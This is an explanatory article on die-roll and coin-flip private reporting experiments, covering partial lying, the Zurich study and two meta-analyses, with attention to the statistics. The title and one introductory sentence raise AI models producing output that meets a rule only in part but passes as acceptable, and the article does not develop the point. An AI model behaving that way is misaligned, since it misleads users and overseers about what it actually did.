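# Partial lying in private reporting experiments, and partial compliance by AI models

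## How a private die roll can show that people lie

In a private reporting task, a participant sees a random outcome that nobody else can see, such as a die roll or a coin flip, and earns money based on what they report. Economists and psychologists use the task to study honesty, and some call it a cheating game or a die-under-cup task. A participant can lie without any risk of exposure, but researchers can estimate roughly how much lying went on from the reports of the whole group.

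Many participants in these experiments tell the truth, and some claim the highest payment. Others, puzzlingly, lie but claim less than they could, although a bigger lie would have been just as safe. The leading explanations combine a dislike of lying with a wish to look honest. A newer question is whether anything similar happens when an AI model produces output that meets only part of a rule or request but can pass as acceptable. Any such comparison depends on what the human experiments can show without identifying individual liars.

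### What the participant does

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced the die-roll version as a short addition to the end of other laboratory sessions. Participants read on a computer screen that they would each receive a small extra payment for filling in a questionnaire, and that a die roll would determine the amount. A 1 paid one Swiss franc, a 2 paid two, and so on up to five francs for a 5, but a 6 paid nothing. Each participant rolled a die, remembered the first number, and typed it in on the last screen along with the payment it earned.

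The experimenters took care to make it obvious that nobody could check the roll. They stayed out of the room and invited participants to roll again as often as they liked, ostensibly to make sure that the die worked, with a reminder on every screen that only the first roll counted. After a second roll, the die no longer showed what the first roll had been. The extra rolls also made lying easier because someone who rolled a 2 and then a 4 could report the 4, which had really come up. In later versions, experimenters put the die under a cup to make the privacy more convincing.

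A participant who cares only about money would report a 5 whatever the die showed, because the payment depends only on the number typed in and no number carries a penalty. This participant would earn 5 francs every time, while honest participants earn 2.50 francs on average. Reporting a 4 would earn a franc less and be no safer. If everybody reasoned like this, every report would be a 5, so a report below 5 means that the person either cared about something besides money or made a mistake.

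The true outcome is the number the participant rolled. A maximal lie is a false report of the outcome that pays most, here a 5. A partial lie is a false report that pays more than the truth but less than the maximum, such as reporting a 4 after rolling a 2. A downward lie pays less than the truth, such as reporting a 3 after rolling a 4. A participant who rolls a 4 can gain only by a maximal lie, and one who rolls a 5 cannot gain by lying.

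### What a group's reports can establish

A single report of 5 can't show that the person lied, because about one in six honest participants will roll a 5. The researcher can judge the reports of a group but never an individual report, and Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, treat this as the defining feature of the task. Judging a group is possible because each number should make up about a sixth of the reports if the die is fair and everyone is honest. If ten people all report a 5, any one of them may be telling the truth, but the chance of ten fair rolls all landing on 5 is about one in 60 million.

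Abeler and colleagues point out that when the same person reports many times, luck becomes a less and less plausible explanation for a run of high reports. Someone who claims the winning side of a coin on 20 flips out of 20 has either lied or had luck of about one in a million. Most experiments ask for only one report, though, which isn't enough to tell whether a particular person lied.

A coin makes the arithmetic easiest to follow. Suppose that 100 people each flip a fair coin in private, and that heads pays and tails does not. About 50 of them should see tails. If only 30 report tails, about 20 people who saw tails must have reported heads. The estimated lying rate is

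1 − 30/50 = 0.40, or 40%.

The denominator is 50 rather than 100 because the people who saw heads had nothing to gain by lying. Some of them would have lied if they had seen tails. So the 40% is an estimate of how often people lie when they lose. With only one flip per person, we can't tell whether 40% of people always lie when they lose and the rest never do, or whether everyone has a 40% chance of lying.

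The calculation also assumes that nobody reports an outcome that pays less than the true one. Harmon (2021) states this formally in *Measuring Individual Dishonesty Using (Repeated) Probabilistic Lying Games*. If *m* is the reported outcome minus the true one, with outcomes ordered by what they pay, then the probability that *m* is below zero is zero for every person and every true outcome. If some people do report a lower-paying outcome, the estimate is too low. Suppose five of the people who saw heads report tails. Then only 25 of the 30 reports of tails are true, so 25 of the 50 losers lied, which is 50% rather than the estimated 40%.

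A downward lie about a single coin flip gives up the entire prize, so it is hard to see why anyone would tell one. With a die, the assumption that nobody lies downward is a little less safe. A participant who rolls a 5 might report a 4 to avoid looking like a cheat, which costs one franc. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi raise the possibility that some people report less than they rolled to be believed.

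### How far chance can mislead

The coin example gives only a rough estimate of how many people lied, because 100 fair flips rarely produce exactly 50 tails. In about 95 groups out of 100, the number of tails will be between 40 and 60. If only 40 people saw tails, the 30 reports of tails mean that 10 of those 40 lied, or 25%. If 60 saw tails, 30 of them lied, or 50%.

There is further uncertainty on top of this. Researchers usually want to know how likely people are to lie if they lose, and the people who happened to lose are only a sample. Hugh-Jones (2019), in *True lies*, describes the standard way to allow for both problems. Take the share of people who reported heads, find its confidence interval with an ordinary binomial test, and convert each end of that interval into a lying rate:

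lying rate = (share reporting the good outcome − share expected to see it) / share expected to see the bad outcome.

In the example, 70% reported heads, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 79%. The corresponding range for the lying rate is 20% to 58%, which is wide for an experiment with 100 people. It is much more certain that somebody lied, because 100 honest people would report 30 or fewer tails only about once in 25,000 tries.

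Smaller groups give less reliable estimates. In an example from the documentation of *truelies*, a software package for these calculations, 33 of 50 people report heads. The estimated lying rate is 31%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. Hugh-Jones considers the standard method safe with about 100 or more participants. But according to the Bayesian calculation in the same article, an experiment with 100 participants would detect a true lying rate of 25% about four times in five, and a rate of 10% only about one time in five.

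Some published results have looked more precise than they were. Hugh-Jones tested an earlier method, by Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval, that estimated the share of losers in the sample who lied but ignored that those losers are themselves a sample. In simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true lying rate only 71% of the time. This matters most when comparing groups, because a gap of ten or twenty percentage points may be due entirely to chance in the coin flips.

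A check against recorded coin flips supports the basic method. In *Cheaters, Liars, or Both?*, Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and colleagues had participants flip a virtual coin on a website that secretly stored the results. In the laboratory group, 72 of 93 people reported the winning side, which gives a lying rate of 55% under the formula. The stored results showed that 59% of the people without a genuine win had claimed one. This small gap is partly due to a difference in definition, because the 59% includes some people who never flipped the coin, while the formula in effect credits half of those people with a win.

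### Why a die can reveal partial lies

One coin flip has two outcomes, so a person who loses can only tell the truth or claim the whole prize. A person who would have told a small lie must choose between a maximal lie and none, and the data cannot show which option such people chose. Several flips with a payment for each head would allow partial lies, since a participant could add one head to the true count.

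A six-sided die already has that middle ground, so partial lies can show up in the counts. If 600 participants reported honestly under the payment rule above, each number would be reported about 100 times. If some lied, but every liar told the maximal lie, the count at 5 would rise and any other count could rise only by chance. Chance would rarely push the number of 4s above 120. If 160 people reported a 4, about 60 of those reports would have to be false, because only about 100 people would have rolled one. Assuming nobody lies downward, the false reports would be partial lies by people who rolled something worth less. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found more 4s than honest reporting would produce.

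The excess of reported 4s gives only the minimum number of partial lies. Some people who rolled a 4 probably reported a 5, and the partial liars who replaced them in the count don't add to the excess. At lower numbers, the lies can cancel out completely. If 30 people who rolled a 1 report a 3 while 30 who rolled a 3 report a 5, the count at 3 stays at 100 and the partial lies are invisible. The assumption that nobody lies downward also matters more here than in the coin example, because people who rolled a 5 and reported a 4 out of modesty would add to the same excess.

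To estimate how many people lied, rather than how much they lied, researchers count reports of the lowest-paying outcome. No one can increase their payoff by falsely reporting that outcome. If 8% of participants report it when about 17% should have rolled it, then a little over half of those who rolled it lied. In *The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis of experiments on dishonesty, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig treat this share as an upper bound on the share of liars in the whole group, because the people who rolled the worst number had the most to gain from lying.

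The average report is less informative than either of these counts. One participant who rolls a 6 and claims five francs raises the group's total by as much as five participants who each add one franc. Harmon distinguishes two decisions, whether to lie and how much to lie by. A coin flip isolates the first, but a die roll mixes the two, and Harmon shows that there is no general way to separate them from the reports alone. The shape of the distribution can prove that some people told partial lies, but working out how many did requires further assumptions about what the people who reported each number had actually rolled.

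### Other experiments on lying

The private reporting task differs from two other common designs. In a sender-receiver game, one participant knows what two options will pay each player and sends a true or false message about them to a second participant, who then chooses between them. The experimenter can tell whether each message is true, but the sender's motives are harder to infer because a lie usually takes money from the other player, and some truthful senders do not expect the receiver to follow their advice. In the matrix task, participants search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to exactly 10, mark their own work and claim a payment for each grid solved. The researcher does not know in advance how honest scores will be distributed, and so needs either a control group whose answers are checked or a hidden way to match claims to answer sheets. A false claim may also be an innocent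 miscount or an attempt to look competent, and a perfect score on a hard test arouses suspicion that a reported 5 on a die does not.

### Two reasons to hold back

Abeler and colleagues formalize many explanations for why people do not simply report the outcome that pays most, and two ideas recur in them. One is a lying cost, the loss that a person feels from saying something false, regardless of who knows. This cost depends on the true outcome and the report, so a person would feel it even if the report could never arouse suspicion.

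A reputation concern is the loss a person feels from being thought a liar by an audience, which may be the experimenter, another person or the reporter's own later self. An audience that sees only the report can judge only how likely that report is to be a lie, so this loss grows with the share of liars among people who make the same report.

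## The Zurich die-roll experiment

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran their sessions in Zurich from summer 2004 to spring 2007, with students from the University of Zurich and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. They circulated a working paper from 2008 and published the journal article in 2013. The most profitable lie was to report a 5 after rolling a 6, which paid nothing. This lie gained about four dollars, as a franc was worth about 80 US cents at the time. Participants who rolled a 6 also had an excuse to lie, because they might feel entitled to correct the unfairness of getting nothing for the highest number.

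The experimenters could not see the roll, but they knew who had reported what. They paid people in person and later compared names and fields of study to find out who had taken part more than once. So participants who claimed 5 francs could still wonder what the experimenters thought of them.

### What 389 people reported

The basic version had 389 first-time participants. If all of them had been honest, each payment would have drawn about 65 claims, or 16.7%.

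| Payment claimed (francs) | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a reported 6) | 25 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 28 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 45 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 49 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 106 | 27.2% |
| 5 | 136 | 35.0% |

The average claim was 3.52 francs, compared with the 2.50 expected if everyone had reported honestly. Participants claimed one of the four lowest payments 29 percentage points less often than expected under honest reporting. If nobody claimed a lower payment than their roll earned, then at least about 29% of participants claimed a 4 or a 5 after rolling a number that paid less, allowing for chance variation in the rolls.

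Participants reported a surprisingly high number of 4s, 106 in all. If everyone had reported honestly, a count at least that high would occur less than once in a million repetitions of the experiment. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi argue that a simple dislike of lying could not produce this excess.

### How many were honest, and how many lied partially

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate the share of honest people from the 25 who claimed nothing. They assume that all 25 really rolled a 6. Honest people roll every number equally often, so if 6.4% of participants rolled a 6 and admitted it, about as many honest people should stand behind each of the other five numbers:

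6 × 6.4% = 39%.

This estimate is a maximum, because anyone who rolled a better number and claimed 0 anyway would inflate it. It is also imprecise, because it is based on only 25 people, and the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 56%. It covers only people who would tell the truth even after the worst roll, so it leaves out someone who would admit to a 3 but not to a 6.

The estimate for income maximizers, who would claim 5 francs whatever they rolled, starts from the other end of the table. About 16.7% of participants should have rolled a 5. If all of them reported it, the remaining 18.3% who claimed a 5 were lying. Some income maximizers really did roll a 5, though, and the 18.3% misses them. Only five in six would have rolled something else, so the estimate needs scaling up:

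(35.0% − 16.7%) × 6/5 = 22%.

This too is a maximum, because some of the false 5s may have come from people who limit how much they lie. Someone willing to overstate their payoff by one franc but not by three would claim a 5 after rolling a 4, and would look like an income maximizer in these data. The maximum also assumes that nobody who rolled a 5 claimed less. If one in ten of them did, it would rise to 24%.

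Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that another 20% or so of participants were partial liars. They don't show the calculation, but they probably based it on the number of 4s. Of the 27.2% of participants who claimed a 4, the honest group should account for 6.4 percentage points, which leaves 20.8%. But some of these people may have told the truth, because a person who would lie after a bad roll might be content with a 4. If everyone who rolled a 4 reported it, only about 11% of participants falsely claimed one. The share who falsely claimed a 4 is therefore between about 11% and 21%, before allowing for chance.

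The three estimates add up to only 81%. Claims of 1, 2 or 3 francs beyond those expected from the honest group account for about 12% of participants, most of the missing 19%. Some of these people were surely partial liars too, such as a person who rolled a 6 and claimed 3 francs. Others may have truthfully reported a 2 but would have lied if they had rolled a 6. The remaining 7% or so belong to neither the honest group nor the income maximizers, but rolled a 5 and had nothing to gain by lying.

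The people whose honesty or choice of lie depended on the roll make up about 39% of participants, roughly as many as the honest group. It would be wrong to call them all partial liars.

The shares of honest people and income maximizers differ between samples. The same method gave about 58% honest people and 14.5% income maximizers in *To Cheat or Not To Cheat*, a genetic study that used a die-roll task in which a 6 paid most. In that study too, significantly more than a sixth of participants claimed the second-highest payment.

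### Changing the stakes, the victim and the audience

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi next changed one feature of the task at a time. In each of these sessions, some people got the changed version and others got the basic one. This mattered because the task always followed another experiment, which might have left people feeling generous or greedy.

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the changed version first, then the basic version from the same sessions. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large, across all six payments, if the change had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

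| Change | People | Claimed 0 | Claimed 4 | Claimed 5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments tripled | 80 / 79 | 11.3% / 2.5% | 27.5% / 17.7% | 32.5% / 39.2% | 0.10 |
| 4.90 francs for a 4 | 125 / 128 | 8.0% / 7.0% | 29.6% / 24.2% | 32.0% / 42.2% | 0.52 |
| Lie costs another participant | 78 / 80 | 9.0% / 8.8% | 25.6% / 40.0% | 26.9% / 27.5% | 0.34 |
| Double anonymity | 137 / 140 | 6.6% / 5.7% | 24.1% / 28.6% | 32.8% / 29.3% | 0.97 |

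Tripling the payments raised the top prize to 15 francs. Higher stakes might tempt people to lie more or make a lie feel worse, and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that the two effects may have cancelled out. Alternatively, the amount of money may not matter to people when they decide whether to lie. The data can't settle this. Nine people claimed nothing in the high-stakes group and only two in the comparison group, so the method that gave the earlier 39% estimate would imply that 68% of the high-stakes group and 15% of the comparison group were honest, and neither estimate is credible. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026), a die-roll experiment with a broader online sample from the United Kingdom, provides better evidence and also found that lying did not respond to stakes.

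In the 4.90-franc version, a 5 paid only ten centimes more than a 4. If people weigh money against the discomfort of a bigger lie, many should then settle for the 4. Fewer people did claim a 5, but the difference could easily be chance, and the same shift appeared in the high-stakes sessions, where a 4 had not become relatively more attractive. Still, 32% claimed a 5 when only about 17% should have rolled one, so roughly 15% of participants lied to claim it. They evidently saw little value in a more modest lie, since claiming a 4 would have cost them only ten centimes.

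In the harm version, any part of the 5 francs that the reporter did not claim went to another participant instead of staying with the experimenters. In this version, 25.6% of people reported a 4, against 40.0% in the comparison group, while the share reporting a 5 hardly differed. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi concluded in 2008 that people lie neither more nor less when a lie hurts another participant. In the introduction to their later manuscript, they describe a small reduction in lying, but in the results section they call the shift insignificant and point to the study's limited statistical power. The last reading is the safest because, with about 80 people in each group, the experiment neither establishes an effect of harm nor rules one out.

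The double-anonymous version is the most relevant to reputation concerns. Each participant picked an envelope from a box, so that nobody would suspect a hidden mark, and found five one-franc coins and an empty envelope inside. They rolled the die, took the coins they claimed to have earned and sealed the rest in the empty envelope. The experimenters had packed the coins so that nobody could hear how many a person took. In the comparison group, participants left the sealed envelope on their desks, where the experimenters could match it to a person. In the double-anonymous group, they dropped it into a box by the door, so the experimenters could not learn who had claimed what.

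Partial lying persisted even when the experimenter could not connect a claim to a person. In that condition, 24.1% of participants took 4 francs, significantly more than the sixth expected if everyone reported honestly. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi therefore conclude that a wish to look personally honest to the experimenter explains only a little of the partial lying. They suspect that people want to keep a good opinion of themselves, an idea that later researchers tested more directly.

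The result shows that some partial lying persists under anonymity, but it is weaker evidence about how much. The 95% interval for the change in the share of 4s runs from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The comparison group had only about 12 points more 4s than honesty would produce, so anonymity could have removed half of that excess without the experiment detecting it. Participants may also have cared how their group as a whole would look, or what people outside the experiment would think. In the 2008 version, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi imagine someone at home or at a bus stop asking afterwards what a participant had reported. The envelope could not prevent such questions, and a participant who rolled a 3 and claimed a 4 could answer that they had honestly reported a lucky roll.

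Small samples limit all four comparisons, especially those for the stakes and harm versions. Comparing two groups of 80 gives at least about an 80% chance of detecting a change in the share of 5s only if the change is at least a little over 20 percentage points. For the 4.90-franc and anonymity versions, the change would have to be at least about 16 or 17 points. Many participants also had little or no room to lie. *Testing the influence of testosterone administration on men’s honesty* makes this point about an earlier die-roll study with 91 participants, whose effective sample was smaller because people who roll high have no reason to misreport. Of 80 people in Zurich, about 27 would have rolled a 4 or a 5, which leaves about 53 who could have told a partial lie.

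The general pattern recurred in every version with a die: some people reported a roll that paid nothing, and more than a sixth claimed a 5. More than a sixth also claimed a 4, although in the comparison group for the high-stakes version the excess was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Choosing a payment without a die

A person might claim 4 francs instead of 5 to avoid looking greedy, even when no lie is involved. To test this, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi removed the die roll and let 34 people choose a payment from 0 to 5 francs for filling in the questionnaire. Twenty-nine (85%) took 5 francs, four took 4 francs and one took 1 franc.

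A few people gave up money even when they could have taken all of it without lying. Such modesty could explain a small part of the partial lying in the main experiment or most of it. Four of these 34 people (12%) chose 4 francs. If the people outside the honest group in the main experiment, about 61% of participants, were equally modest, about 7% of all participants would have claimed a 4 out of modesty, compared with the 11% or more who falsely claimed one. But because the 12% comes from only four people, its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 27%.

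### Taking part a second time

Because the experimenters added the task to other people's sessions, 111 participants did it at least twice. The share who claimed a 4 or a 5 rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second. This change is far too large to be due to chance, and it is the clearest effect in the study. Most of the increase came from claims of 5, the maximum, which rose from 31.5% to 52.3%, while claims of 4 rose from 20.7% to 25.2%.

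The estimates for second-time participants are 27% honest and at most 42% income-maximizing. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found no difference between the first reports of people who came back and those of people who did not, so the rise in lying probably wasn't caused by unusually dishonest people returning. Some people may not have quite believed that lying was safe until they had tried the task and nothing happened. The design cannot confirm this because the experimenters did not randomly assign people to take part again.

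Following the same people over time also gives a rough idea of whether partial liars are a distinct type. Of the 23 who claimed a 4 the first time, 15 claimed a 5 the second time and five claimed a 4 again. The 35 who first claimed a 5 split in almost the same proportions, with 23 claiming a 5 again and eight claiming a 4. If claiming a 4 reflected a settled personal limit, the two groups should have differed. But both groups were small, and some of the first-time 4s were honest rolls.

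Honesty looks more stable. Twenty-five people claimed 3 francs or less on their second try, when lying was most common. Their first reports were spread fairly evenly over the six payments, as honest rolls would be. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi count these 25 as honest, add the honest people who must have rolled a 4 or a 5 the second time, and estimate that about 35% of people were honest. Counting zeros gives a lower estimate of 27%, but that estimate depends on just five people.

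### What participants expected of one another

Claiming a 4 disguises a lie only if the people judging the claim find a 4 more believable than a 5. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi therefore asked another 60 people to read the instructions and guess what percentage of earlier participants had claimed each payment. A perfect guess earned 5 francs, and each percentage point of error reduced the payment by 4 centimes. Nineteen of the 60 had done the die-roll task before.

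Of the 41 newcomers, 25 (61%) did not expect 4s to be over-reported, compared with six of the 19 people with experience (32%). On average, newcomers guessed that 16.8% had claimed a 4, almost exactly the share that honest reporting would produce, and that 28.2% had claimed a 5.

To someone with these beliefs, a claim of 4 seems honest because people appear to report 4s no more often than a fair die would produce them. A 5 is more suspicious, since if 28% claim it and only 17% roll it, about four in ten of those claims are false. A liar who assumes that others think the same way can avoid most of the suspicion by claiming a 4 and giving up one franc. The same reasoning could also ease the liar's conscience, since a person who believes that hardly anyone lies by claiming a 4 can feel less like a typical liar.

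A reported 4 may not have been more likely to be true than a reported 5. If everyone who rolled a 5 reported it, about 52% of the reported 5s were false, compared with between 39% and 76% of the reported 4s, depending on how many people who rolled a 4 reported a 5 instead. Any advantage in claiming a 4 may therefore have come from people's beliefs about each other, which were partly wrong.

The disguise can fail even with people who don't expect false 4s. Twelve of the 41 newcomers thought all six payments would be equally common, so a liar would look no more honest to them by reporting a 4 instead of a 5. Among all 60 people, about half expected more 5s than 4s, the belief that makes a 4 look more honest, and about a third expected the reverse.

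Experience made people more suspicious of 4s, but a 4 still looked safer to claim than a 5. The 19 experienced participants guessed on average that 22.6% had claimed a 4 and 47.6% had claimed a 5. Consistent with this, people who took part twice claimed many more 5s the second time but still claimed 4s.

These beliefs may not be typical. The newcomers in Zurich overestimated others' honesty. Their average guesses imply that people gave up 39% of the maximum payment, but the 389 participants in the basic version gave up only 30%. Participants in the die-roll part of *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* underestimated it. They gave up 31% of the maximum on average but expected their peers to give up only 13%. An audience that suspicious would expect most liars to claim the maximum, so a slightly lower claim could still look honest.

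## What 90 studies show when pooled

The Zurich participants were students, and their task had the unusual rule that a 6 paid nothing. Abeler and colleagues pooled 90 studies to see whether people elsewhere report the same way, in a meta-study that *Econometrica* accepted in 2019. It covers 429 treatments (separate versions of an experiment), 44,390 people in 47 countries and 270,616 reports. A little over half of the participants were students, and the others included children, bankers and nuns.

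A study qualified if participants reported a private random draw, the experimenter knew the odds but not the outcome, and nobody's payment depended on what other participants did. These rules exclude sender-receiver games and the matrix task. Abeler and colleagues obtained the raw data for 54 of the studies and reconstructed the data for the rest from graphs and tables, so they could run analyses the original researchers had not.

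### One scale for coins and dice

A coin flip and a die roll are hard to compare directly, so Abeler and colleagues convert every report into a standardized report, which depends only on what the report pays. If *p* is the payment for a report and *h* is the average payment that honest people would earn, then

standardized report = (*p* − *h*) / (*h* − lowest payment), when *p* is below *h*

standardized report = (*p* − *h*) / (highest payment − *h*), when *p* is equal to *h* or above it.

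The lowest-paying report scores −1 and the highest +1. On an ordinary die with equal steps in payment, the six reports score −1, −0.6, −0.2, +0.2, +0.6 and +1. An honest group averages about 0, and a group in which everyone claims the maximum averages 1. In the basic Zurich version, people claimed 3.52 francs on average, honest people would have earned 2.50, and the maximum was 5:

(3.52 − 2.50) / (5 − 2.50) = 0.41.

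The Zurich group took about 41% of the extra money they could have gained by lying. The average across the pooled studies is only 23.4%, so people gave up about three quarters of the possible gain. In a task that pays between nothing and a dollar, they took home 62 cents on average, compared with the 50 cents they would have earned by reporting honestly.

Much of the gap between 0.41 and 0.234 comes from how the pooled average is weighted. Every report counts equally, so someone who reports 40 coin flips counts 40 times as much as someone who reports one die roll. About a quarter of the participants reported repeatedly, but they supplied nearly 88% of the reports. Their reports were also 0.118 lower after adjustment for other differences between the studies. When Abeler and colleagues gave each person equal weight, the average rose to 0.321, which means people gave up about two thirds of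 the possible gain.

Two features of the Zurich experiment may account for some of the remaining difference. Its subjects were students, who score about 0.1 higher than other people on this scale. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also suggested extra rolls, which is associated with reports that are 0.037 higher across all the studies and 0.168 higher within the three studies that varied this feature.

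### The second-highest report

Abeler and colleagues draw four findings from the pooled data:

1. The average report stays far below the maximum.
2. People in the same treatment never all make the same report, and in almost every treatment each possible report has some takers, including the one that pays least.
3. When all outcomes are equally likely, people report the better-paying ones at least as often as the worse-paying ones.
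4. When there are more than three possible outcomes, people report some outcomes below the maximum more often than chance would produce them.

The fourth finding matters most for partial lying. In almost all treatments with six equally likely outcomes, more than a sixth of participants made the second-highest report, and a sixth is the share expected if everyone reports honestly. The same kind of excess appeared in tasks with ten outcomes. The high number of 4s in Zurich was therefore not a local fluke or a result of the rule about 6s.

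On the study's companion website, Abeler and colleagues suggest that people may think the top number looks suspicious or may not want to report a number too far from their roll. The pooled counts fit both explanations.

### What the average conceals

Possibly no single participant gave up three quarters of the gain. An honest person gives up all of it, a maximal liar gives up none, and a partial liar gives up some. Very different groups can produce the same average. Here are three imaginary groups rolling an ordinary die, each with an average standardized report of about 0.23:

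| Group | False reports | Share reporting a 5 | Share reporting a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% always claim a 6, the rest are honest | 19% | 13% | 36% |
| 70% add one to any roll below 6, the rest are honest | 58% | 17% | 28% |
| 15% always claim a 6, 12.5% turn any roll below 5 into a 5, the rest are honest | 21% | 22.5% | 29% |

False reports are three times as common in the second group as in the first, although both groups take the same amount of money. Only the third group reports too many 5s, which real participants also do. Even in the third group, nearly three quarters never lie. Real groups are surely more mixed, but the example shows why a low average doesn't mean that most people lie a little.

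Repeated tasks give some information about individuals. Abeler and colleagues examined experiments where people reported between 10 and 40 draws with two equally likely outcomes. Only 3.6% of participants claimed the winning outcome every time, and 6.7% claimed it more than 80% of the time. In the Zurich data, up to 22% of participants could have been income maximizers.

The low figure may understate how many people would claim the maximum in a single roll. A long run of reported wins looks like lying, so people who want to seem honest have more reason to hold back when the task is repeated. Within the repeated experiments, reports barely moved towards the maximum with practice, and the standardized report rose by about 0.001 per round.

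### A second meta-analysis, with four tasks

Gerlach and colleagues published the other large meta-analysis in 2019. It covers sender-receiver games and matrix tasks as well as coins and dice. The abstract lists 565 experiments, but the counts in the main text add up to 558, with 44,050 choices. Each experiment had to give people only one chance to lie, guarantee anonymity, pay the liar and impose no penalty. It also needed a clear benchmark for what honest people would have reported.

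The averages below leave out 50 experiments that reminded people about ethics or informed them about other people's honesty.

| Task | Experiments | Choices | Standardized report | Estimated share who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | 165 | 9,243 | 0.51 | 51% |
| Coin flip | 163 | 13,879 | 0.31 | 30% |
| Die roll | 129 | 14,835 | 0.30 | 52% |
| Matrix task | 101 | 6,093 | 0.17 | 48% |

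The coin and die averages are close to the 0.321 that Abeler and colleagues found when they weighted each person equally. This agreement suggests that the calculations are sound, but it is not independent confirmation, because the two meta-analyses share many experiments.

People took about the same share of the possible gain with coins as with dice, but more of them lied with dice. Among people who got the worst outcome, an estimated 30% lied with a coin and 52% with a die (last column). The gap is 17 percentage points after adjusting for setting, type of participant and size of reward.

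Partial lying would explain this, because some people who would refuse to falsely claim a whole prize may accept the smaller lies that a die allows. More people would then lie, but by less on average, and the total taken could stay the same. Gerlach and colleagues did not randomly assign people to coins or dice, so another difference between the experiments could explain the gap. They take the gap as a reason not to treat the two tasks as interchangeable. Abeler and colleagues compared average reports rather than the share of liars, and found no significant difference between coins and dice.

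Results from the matrix task suggest that people may stop short of the maximum to keep their claims believable. About as many people lied in it as with dice, but they took only a little over half as much of the possible gain. On average, liars falsely claimed about four of the roughly 14 grids they had not solved. In 91% of the matrix experiments nobody solved every grid, so a perfect score would have been hard to believe. Across the die and matrix experiments together, people took more of the possible gain when an honest person had a better chance of reaching the maximum, but they were no more likely to lie.

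This fits the idea that people avoid claims others would doubt. But the matrix task differs from a die roll in other ways. Lying about skill may feel worse than lying about luck, and 75% of the matrix experiments secretly tracked individual performance, which some participants may have suspected.

### Reporting the better of two rolls

Gerlach and colleagues also describe how the die reports could arise even if nobody worried about looking suspicious. People may roll twice and report the higher number. If everyone did this, about 31% would report the highest number and 25% the second-highest. In the pooled experiments with a single die roll, about 30% reported the highest number.

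Some of the excess second-highest reports could therefore come from people who saw that number on a later roll. Their reports would still be partial lies, since only the first roll counts, but they would have reported a 5 because no 6 came up. People also reported higher numbers after being invited to roll again, which fits this explanation.

Reporting the better of two rolls can't explain all the results, though. If everyone did this, only about 3% would report the lowest number, but 7% did. The average standardized report would be 0.39 instead of 0.30. A mixture of honest people, people who use a second roll and people who invent a number would fit better.

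### Differences between people and settings

Both meta-analyses found small gender differences. Gerlach and colleagues estimate that 42% of men and 38% of women lied, and Abeler and colleagues found that women's standardized reports were 0.057 lower than men's. Older people also lied slightly less. In the data of Gerlach and colleagues, standardized reports were about 0.003 lower for each additional year of age, which would put a 60-year-old about 0.11 below a 20-year-old. Because the older and younger participants were born at different times, these comparisons cannot separate the effect of aging from differences between generations.

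Abeler and colleagues found that students lied more than other people, while Gerlach and colleagues found no overall difference between non-students and non-economics students. The first result is more convincing for coin and dice tasks, because it also appears within eight studies in which both groups did the same task. Gerlach and colleagues mostly compared different experiments, and they included tasks in which non-students may behave differently. In sender-receiver games, for example, non-students lied more.

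They also disagree about lies that take money from another participant, a question that the Zurich experiment was too small to settle. Abeler and colleagues found that such lies lowered standardized reports by 0.045 across all studies and by 0.095 within the six studies that varied who paid. Gerlach and colleagues found an effect only in sender-receiver games, but they measured how much lying changed with each extra dollar of possible harm, not whether it changed when there was a victim at all. People might care whether a lie has a victim without caring much about the exact amount. The six studies that varied who paid suggest a modest reduction in lying when another participant loses money.

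Both analyses found similar results on average in laboratory experiments and in online or telephone ones, although Gerlach and colleagues found that people lied less about coin flips when they reported remotely. In one German telephone experiment in their data, 658 people reported a single coin flip, and only about 44% claimed the winning side. If everyone had been honest, a share that low would occur less than once in 200 such experiments. Some of these people may have given up a prize by reporting a loss when they had won, so the assumption that nobody does this may sometimes be wrong.

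### Results that never reached a journal

Researchers may be more likely to publish an experiment if it finds a lot of lying or a large difference between two treatments. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of this publication bias in almost all their measures. Two standard corrections lowered the average standardized report for die rolls, while one correction raised it for sender-receiver games. These corrections depend on guesses about which results are missing, and different methods can give different answers.

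If the corrections for dice are right, people are somewhat more honest than the pooled averages suggest. Selective publication probably has less effect on the excess of second-highest reports. Most of these researchers were studying something else, such as gender or the effect of a reminder, so they had little reason to withhold a result because too few people reported a 5.

### Whether higher stakes increase lying

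The possible gain from lying in the pooled studies ranged from a few cents to $50, with an average of about $4.50. Abeler and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar lowers the standardized report by 0.005 when they compare all the studies, and raises it by 0.003 within the 11 studies that varied the stakes. Both effects are tiny for a change of a few dollars, but over $50 they would add up to a fall of 0.25 or a rise of 0.15, so the pooled data are less informative about large sums. They also split the experiments with six outcomes into four groups by stakes, and in every group more than a sixth of people made the second-highest report.

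Gerlach and colleagues examined 33 studies that randomly assigned people to higher or lower rewards. Higher rewards increased lying in sender-receiver games but not in the other three tasks. Even in those games, the size of the reward increase did not predict the size of the increase in lying, which makes it doubtful that money alone caused the increase.

Kajackaite and Gneezy suggested in *Incentives and cheating* (2017) that a bigger prize may also make people more afraid of exposure, which would offset the temptation to lie. Even someone rolling a die in private might imagine a hidden camera. The study therefore compared reports of a physical outcome with reports about a thought, which no camera could record. In the second version, participants predicted the result of a random draw in their heads, saw the result, and reported whether they had been right.

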